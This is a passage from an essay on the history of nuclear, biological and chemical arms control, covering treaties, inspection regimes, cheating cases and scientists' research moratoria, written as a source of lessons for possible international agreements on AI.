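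### Did the Cuban missile crisis produce the treaty?

Many writers on AI treat the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as the shock that made arms control possible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, quotes a retired diplomat who called it "the trigger". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite it as evidence that a grave threat can bring even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. He argues that beliefs like this led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive.

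The test-ban talks support a weaker claim. Fear seems to have got Washington and Moscow to sign a partial ban, which required no inspections, but not a full one. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, America and Britain had offered a ban that exempted underground tests, and Moscow had turned it down. After the crisis both Washington and Moscow wanted an agreement more, but they still could not settle on the number of inspections for a full ban.

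The treaty also required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up little. Both had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, including a Soviet explosion of about 50 megatons in October 1961. Khrushchev was falling out with China, and Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Campaigners had some influence in the final stages of the test ban. Scientists at a Pugwash meeting in September 1962 suggested sealed, unmanned seismic stations, and in December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American group campaigning against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the spring of 1963. He then organised a publicity drive for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

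Lawrence Wittner's history *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) gives the protest movement most of the credit for nuclear arms control agreements. The movement deserves a good deal of credit for the 1963 test ban, since without the outcry over fallout the two governments would have had little reason to stop testing in the air. But fallout had been its main argument, and the treaty removed the fallout without stopping the arms race. America and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. The protests shrank, and a treaty signed in 1996 to ban all nuclear tests has still not entered into force.

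### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Ireland had raised the problem at the UN in 1958, and diplomats went on to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without a mass movement behind them. The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and get access to the technology.

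Most of the countries without bombs had no weapons programme to give up, and the deal gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not start one. Many worried more about business, because inspections might expose the secrets of their nuclear industries while their American and British competitors were not inspected. According to Baker, the nuclear powers eased this worry by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection.

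Washington and Moscow gained more obviously from the NPT, since each wanted to keep the bomb from its own allies as well as the other's. Hatz reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to forgo a weapon that only the United States had. By 1968 both countries had thousands, and the treaty preserved a position that suited them. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a limit on AI may have to wait until neither leading country expects to win the race to develop it.

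### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. Baker describes them as essentially an audit. Each government declares its nuclear facilities, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and makes the operators keep accounts of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They also fit seals and cameras so they don't have to recount a store that nobody has opened.

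The agency tries to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of material, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a bomb may need only an eighth to a half as much. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

A state that skims nuclear material can take a lot from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors look for the first kind of theft with quick, rough measurements of many containers, and for the second with precise measurements of a random sample. Suppose a state has skimmed from 10% of the containers in a very large stock. The chance that n randomly chosen containers are all untouched is 0.9ⁿ, so precisely measuring 22 is enough for a 90% chance of catching the theft. If the state had skimmed from only 1%, inspectors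 would have to measure 230, but the state would have had to take ten times as much from each container to get the same total, which a rough check is more likely to reveal. The agency's target is a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

All this cost about $150 million in 2022. Tracking uranium and plutonium works because they are scarce, radioactive and hard to produce, and obtaining them is the most difficult step in making a bomb.

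### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

As far as anyone knows, no state has built a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the NPT, and none has diverted a bomb's worth of material from a declared site under full safeguards. But Baker cites a count of seven members that pursued weapons, most of them using undeclared sites. The original agreements gave inspectors very little power to look for such sites. Negotiators apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find them, and that few states could build a complete fuel cycle in secret.

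Iraq proved them wrong. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings and at secret sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War prevented this. The scale of the programme became clear only in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers after Iraq's defeat.

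Governments responded by drafting the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement that lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors still rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested, because only Iran is known to have worked towards a weapon while applying it. Swabs from three undeclared sites in Iran revealed uranium particles that the country struggled to explain.

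South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six while outside the NPT, dismantled them by 1991, joined the treaty in July 1991 and disclosed the weapons in 1993. Inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check that no uranium was missing, and they were able to do so because the government wanted them to succeed. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the white government was preparing to hand over power, so it had little use for the weapons.

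Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but governments failed to stop its weapons programme. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 to 2002, then collapsed. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, though Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal. It tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT sets no penalties for violations. The IAEA can report them to the Security Council, but it is then up to states to act.

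Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and American pressure also kept countries such as West Germany and South Korea from building them.

### 1972: two rivals agree not to defend themselves

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. They accepted limits on defence because each side expected the other to respond to missile defences by building more missiles to get through them. Both would then have paid for more defences and more missiles without becoming safer.

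Soviet leaders at first supported missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defence was moral and attack was not. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that American scientists helped to change Soviet minds through Pugwash and similar meetings. In the United States, residents of several cities protested against interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 the Senate approved the American system by a single vote.

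Moscow again refused inspectors, and according to Baker the two sides agreed to check compliance only with their own satellites and other remote sensors. Both governments promised not to interfere with them. Satellites were enough because missile defence needs radars the size of large buildings. In 1983 the Americans spotted one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that it broke the treaty.

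### The Freeze, the missiles in Europe and Reykjavik

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In response, NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles there, while offering to negotiate. Millions of Western Europeans demonstrated against the plan over the next four years, but the West German parliament approved the missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

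The American Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 the campaign drew up to a million people to Central Park in New York. Its proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that autumn it won referendums in eight of the nine states that held them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it. Polls usually found that more than 70% of Americans supported a freeze, but the issue was not salient enough to decide how most of them voted for president. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 of the 50 states.

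On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman compared surveys from before and after the broadcast and found that watching it did little to change people's attitudes. The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who had seen it in advance. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Both supporters and opponents of the Freeze could have agreed with that. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, but there were other possible reasons for the change. A NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet intelligence the previous November, and an election was coming.

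Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. That November he and Reagan declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted that Reagan confine his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield partly based in space, to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The summit produced no agreement, but it showed each side how far the other would go on the missiles in Europe.

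### The INF Treaty

Gorbachev dropped the link to missile defence in February 1987. On 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty did not require them to destroy the warheads.

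A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because any missile that inspectors find is a violation, just as any national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Baker adds that a banned missile would also need test flights at banned ranges, which the other side's radar could track.

For the first time, the Soviet Union also accepted regular inspections of its missile sites. Each side told the other where its missiles were, then checked the other's list with tape measures, scales and short-notice visits. The Soviet Union could still build the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so up to 30 American monitors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk to check that it was not making SS-20s. They could not go inside, but they could measure anything large enough to hold an SS-20 as it came out, and X-ray it if necessary.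 Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah. In one of the works that Hatz reviews, Hickey draws the lesson from the INF Treaty that permitted and banned AI systems will have to be easy to tell apart.

The United States had demanded inspections "anywhere, anytime". When Moscow seemed ready to agree, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit secret American sites, and accepted more limited inspections.

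### Protest, build-up or Gorbachev

Reagan's admirers say his military build-up forced Moscow to give in. Historians of the peace movement say protest forced Reagan to negotiate. Many scholars of the Soviet Union credit Gorbachev.

In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. The offer adopted the slogan of European protesters, who had been demanding zero missiles. Some of the officials who favoured it expected the Soviets to refuse, much as some of Truman's officials had expected in 1946. Brezhnev and his next two successors did refuse. The treaty that Gorbachev signed in 1987 was close to the original offer and in some ways went further. Since the American position had changed much less than the Soviet one, the change of leader in Moscow best explains why agreement came when it did.

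Without the American missiles deployed from 1983, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, Gorbachev would have had far less reason to give up more than twice as many of his own. That supports part of the case for Reagan's policy. The larger claim, that the arms race and missile defence forced Moscow to surrender, is weaker, because Gorbachev made his decisive concession while the American missile-defence programme was still running. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, had argued in Moscow that month that such a shield would never work against a large attack.

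The protesters mostly influenced what Western governments said they wanted. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, found in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the Freeze helped to push Reagan into strategic arms talks in 1982. But a freeze that year would have left some 300 SS-20s in place with no American missiles to exchange for them. The movement made it politically damaging for Reagan to have no proposal, and he responded with one that the movement's leaders considered a trick. He made the offer partly for show, but it became binding once someone in Moscow was willing to accept it, which is a reason for campaigners to welcome insincere proposals.

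In July 1991 Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed START I, which cut long-range weapons and extended inspections to them. Each step had made the next easier, and Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But START I still let either side protect itself in a crisis by suspending almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its forces. These treaties, and cuts that governments made on their own, have reduced the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

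### How the limits ended

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. He said the treaty prevented America from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another treaty on long-range missiles, which had never entered into force. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. He had other reasons to build them, but the ABM Treaty's negotiators had wanted to prevent this response in 1972.

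The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Baker calls this the only allegation of serious secret cheating under any of the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. He tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so by the time of the accusation the monitoring relied on satellites and other intelligence. The United States also disliked a ban that did not apply to China, which had built hundreds of missiles in the forbidden range.

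The remaining treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed one five-year extension, which Putin and President Biden used in 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if America did the same. President Trump first called this a good idea but then did not pursue it. "If it expires, it expires," he said in an interview quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026).

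New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it badly negotiated and said that it "is being grossly violated". According to Kiprinform's *Trump rejects Putin offer to extend New START limits after treaty expires* (2026), he was referring to Russia's decision in 2023 to halt inspections. American officials also objected that the treaty left out Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage, and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

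For now, restraint depends on statements. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. Liang also reports that the two sides discussed an informal six-month understanding, which American officials never confirmed. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if America began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

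On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. They repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), gave no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes a mildly encouraging omission: Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that America and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, was unimpressed because the three countries, Britain and France have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he adds that the five made a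 stronger statement on disarmament in 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

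## 1969–2026: biological weapons, a ban without inspection

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own, before any treaty required it, whereas the nuclear powers bargained over nearly every limit they accepted. Biological weapons use organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or the toxins that organisms produce, to harm people, animals or crops. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but not their manufacture, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. By 1969 the American military had worked on them for about 25 years, and its trials in the Pacific suggested that they could infect people over very large areas.

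### Why Nixon gave them up

Public pressure over biological weapons began with an accident in March 1968, when about 6,000 sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Congress started asking about chemical and biological weapons together. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted a review of both, and the White House ordered one on 28 May 1969.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been preparing for such a review for years. While working for the American arms control agency in 1963, he visited the army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, where an officer told him that germs were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason for America to avoid them, because a rich country with nuclear weapons had little to gain by showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill as many people. In 1967 he helped collect about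 5,000 scientists' signatures on a petition to President Johnson, with little effect. Two years later he had better access, because he knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, from Harvard. He privately circulated papers that included 13 pages on the Geneva Protocol. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists these papers beside the official orders.

Officials also doubted the weapons were much use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight affect them unpredictably, and America could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but Laird did not. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the army to defensive research. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, after Meselson wrote a paper on them, and the army destroyed its stocks over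 the next three years.

Military doubts cannot fully explain why Nixon ended the programme. It had only just reached fruition, according to *Biological warfare*, a review by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology. Meselson's argument fits the timing better, because a cheap weapon is more dangerous in other countries' hands if it works.

In the two-state example, a state whose rival is racing gains 2 by racing too. Nixon's advisers judged that gain to be about zero for biological weapons, because the United States had a nuclear deterrent. A state that believes this can stop without trusting its rival, so Nixon did not need to wait for the Soviet Union.

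Lewis (2026) makes a similar military case in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He goes too far in saying that there have been only two small attacks. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. His argument also applies better to armies than to terrorists, because uncontrolled spread would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

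### The Convention of 1972

Britain had suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Several armies had large stocks of chemical weapons and would not give them up soon, so a joint ban might take decades. Britain put forward a draft in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its principles in his announcement. The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

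Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. This test of purpose has lasted well because it covers organisms discovered or made since 1972. But it also makes the same flask of anthrax lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons laboratory, so inspectors would have to judge intent, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had found with plutonium.

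The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Britain's draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the final text omitted this power. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. Britain and the United States doubted that inspection could work, and they did not expect to lose much if another country cheated because they thought biological weapons had little military use.

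Their doubts had a sound technical basis. Nuclear inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because nobody can grow more of it, whereas a single bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A country that cheats therefore needs no stockpile and can wash out its tanks before inspectors visit. Equipment is not reliable evidence either, because brewing equipment can also grow germs for weapons. Lewis recalls that people working on early controls even considered restricting breweries for this reason.

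Lewis also holds that any agreement on AI would first need a shared sense of danger, like the one he thinks the Cuban missile crisis created about nuclear weapons. The Convention shows that states can agree without much fear when they are giving up something they think they do not need. But one of the Convention's three sponsoring governments thought it did need biological weapons.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

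Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and drugs but secretly developed biological weapons, partly with the new methods of genetic engineering. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at its height, and the whole Soviet programme about 60,000. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), confirm the outline but question some of Alibek's more dramatic claims.

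Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had carried on in secret, and the treaty gave them no way to check that Fort Detrick had stopped. The lack of inspectors therefore hid Soviet cheating and also prevented the United States from proving that it was complying.

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. The KGB took away hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat. In 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but could not get anyone to the site. Many Western scientists, including Meselson, found the meat story plausible.

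Meselson could investigate only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team visited in 1992 and 1993, and Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, interviewed the victims' families to find out where each person had been. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team published its results in *Science* in 1994. On 2 April, most victims had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

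Defectors and a change of government exposed the Soviet programme, which the treaty could not do. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and America pressed Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw enough to be convinced that the programme was offensive, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted that the military had caused it and that the country had broken the Convention. In September Russia agreed to further visits, but they petered out within a few years, and Western experts never got into the main military laboratories. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was an offensive programme.

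### The protocol that the United States rejected

In January 1995 members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. After six years the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and many of their vaccine plants. A new international body would visit a random selection of declared sites every year, ask about odd declarations, and investigate suspected violations if enough members agreed.

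On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would help. He said the text would not catch cheats, because they could hide a weapons programme inside a lawful plant or not declare the site.

A made-up case shows how serious this objection is. Suppose that 2,000 sites could make a biological weapon and two of them are doing so. Inspectors recognise a guilty site 80% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent one 5% of the time. If they visit every site, they will suspect about 100 innocent sites and one or two guilty ones, so less than 2% of their suspicions will be correct. If they revisit every suspected site twice, with the same error rates, and clear any that passes a visit, about 80% of the remaining suspicions will be correct, but each guilty site will have about an even chance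 of being cleared. Real repeat visits would do worse, because whatever made an innocent plant look odd the first time would probably still be there.

Supporters replied that the protocol would deter some cheats without having to prove guilt, because a cheat would have to lie in writing and keep the lie consistent in front of visiting specialists. They could also cite Iraq, where UN inspectors learned that the government had imported 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, far more than its hospitals could use. That discovery helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors in Iraq had four years and extra powers granted after the Gulf War, and the visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 had Pasechnik to tell them where to look.

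American drug companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. In biotechnology the secret may be the microbe itself, and an inspector could carry off a strain on a swab. The draft protocol therefore allowed "managed access", under which a company could cover equipment or refuse samples if it found another way to answer the inspectors' questions. This protected the companies but weakened the inspections. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who followed the talks for the Federation of American Scientists, complained that the US government had insisted on weakening the visits and then rejected the protocol for being weak.

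Mahley also said that inspections could reveal gaps in American defences against biological attack. That September *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to test it, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials called both projects defensive and therefore legal. Critics thought America was more likely to be avoiding inspection because of these projects than to protect secrets from terrorists. Under the Convention, the projects' legality depended on what America intended to do with them, which other governments could not check.

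The United States had a strong argument that the draft protocol would not reliably detect violations, but this was a poor reason for having no inspections at all. Many allies would have preferred a weak protocol to none. In December 2001 the United States went beyond rejecting the draft and asked members to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

### How chemical weapons became easier to check

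The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same kind of purpose test, but it also has a full inspection system. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Governments must declare their stocks, their weapons factories and many civilian plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

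Inspection is easier for chemical weapons than for biological ones. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, and the most lethal ones require ingredients with few other uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, with the tightest rules for those with the least civilian use. Inspectors can test for a listed chemical without learning how a company makes its own products, and traces may survive a clean-up.

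The chemical industry also helped write the rules. Companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and they took part in trial inspections to see which methods they could accept. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, which gave American manufacturers a reason to lobby the Senate for it. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea of intrusive inspections in 1987, and both superpowers already intended to get rid of most of their stocks.

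A chemical test can still mislead people who have no access to the site. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, largely because of a soil sample that supposedly contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The United States never produced convincing public evidence that the factory had made any. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, although Lewis describes this as a case of suspected biological weapons.

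The OPCW could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after the country joined the treaty. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. To avoid American air strikes, Syria joined the treaty and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for other countries to destroy, but it kept some back. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that government forces had dropped chlorine on civilians in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical used to purify water, so no stock declaration would have prevented the chlorine attacks.

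The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start, and had revised it with the government many times. Governments then failed to act on the inspectors' findings, much as they had with North Korea. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. The OPCW's members created a new team to identify the culprits, but the heaviest penalty they imposed was to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote, in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the programme.

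### Scientists who stopped their own work

Biologists have twice tried to hold back dangerous research before any government told them to. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

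In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded rules. The riskier an experiment, the more secure its laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the scheme into official guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

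The moratorium lasted about seven months and required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another, relied on the same public funders and would have struggled to publish a forbidden experiment. Nobody was yet selling anything made this way (Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976). A laboratory that waited had good reason to believe its competitors were waiting too. In the terms of the two-state example, p was close to 1 and the gain from defecting was small. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions should act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late." When AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to agree on principles of their own, large companies already led their field.

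The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while Biopreparat was setting out to use the same techniques for weapons. A moratorium among academics did not restrain a secret state programme, and in a larger field it may not restrain individuals either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although the organisers of an international summit had called such editing irresponsible in 2015.

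The second warning came in December 2024, when 38 researchers wrote in *Science* about the danger of "mirror" bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build their proteins from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The researchers warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread without limit. They asked scientists not to create one, and funders not to support attempts, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

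Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who dropped her project. The sacrifice was again small, since mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away and no company depended on them. The signatories also exempted mirror molecules, which chemists hope to turn into long-lasting drugs. Scientists still disagree about how far towards a whole cell such work can safely go. The case is unusual because the researchers acted on a theoretical argument rather than in response to an accident or attack.

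### The Convention in 2025 and 2026

The Convention now has almost every country as a member and a permanent staff of about four, compared with around 500 at the OPCW. In 2022 members set up a working group to propose improvements by the end of 2026 in areas including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group works by consensus, so any government can block its proposals.

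On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise after 24 years of American resistance, and Russia called it "brilliant". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that no expert expects AI to solve the problem by itself, and that some increasingly think true verification is impossible. Fluegel urges diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the president's interest while it lasts. AI could, for example, search public records for signs of secret programmes.

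Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, describes the limited follow-up in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons, and no plan followed. In December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, came to Geneva and listed ways that AI might help, such as filling in forms and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his final paragraph and didn't connect it to AI. The annual meeting of members lasted one day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

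The working group missed its deadline that month and gave itself three more weeks of talks, spread over 2026. *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), by CBW Events, which has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, records only modest progress in February. In August the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that AI's ability to design new viruses made their work urgent. The delegates then refused to confirm some passages they had already accepted in informal talks. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had raised most of the recent objections, but the American delegation also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after Trump's speech. Exporting and importing countries remained far apart on another old dispute, over whether governments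 may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report (CBW Events, 2026), but under the group's rules no passage is final until members accept the whole report. The draft would create a scientific advisory body and a scheme to help poorer countries. As of December 2025, its only provision on verification was another working group, which would develop measures that might or might not be binding.

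The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that AI and other advances were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he asked delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it. If that conference only starts new talks, members may have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to act on the results.

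## 2014–2023: warnings about AI reach heads of government

Few of the people who worried about superintelligence in 2014 built AI, so they could not start by postponing their own experiments, as the biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 could. The machine they feared did not exist, so they also could not point to an event like Hiroshima, as the atomic scientists could in 1945. Until 2023 they mostly asked for more research, and many thought that asking for anything stronger would do harm.

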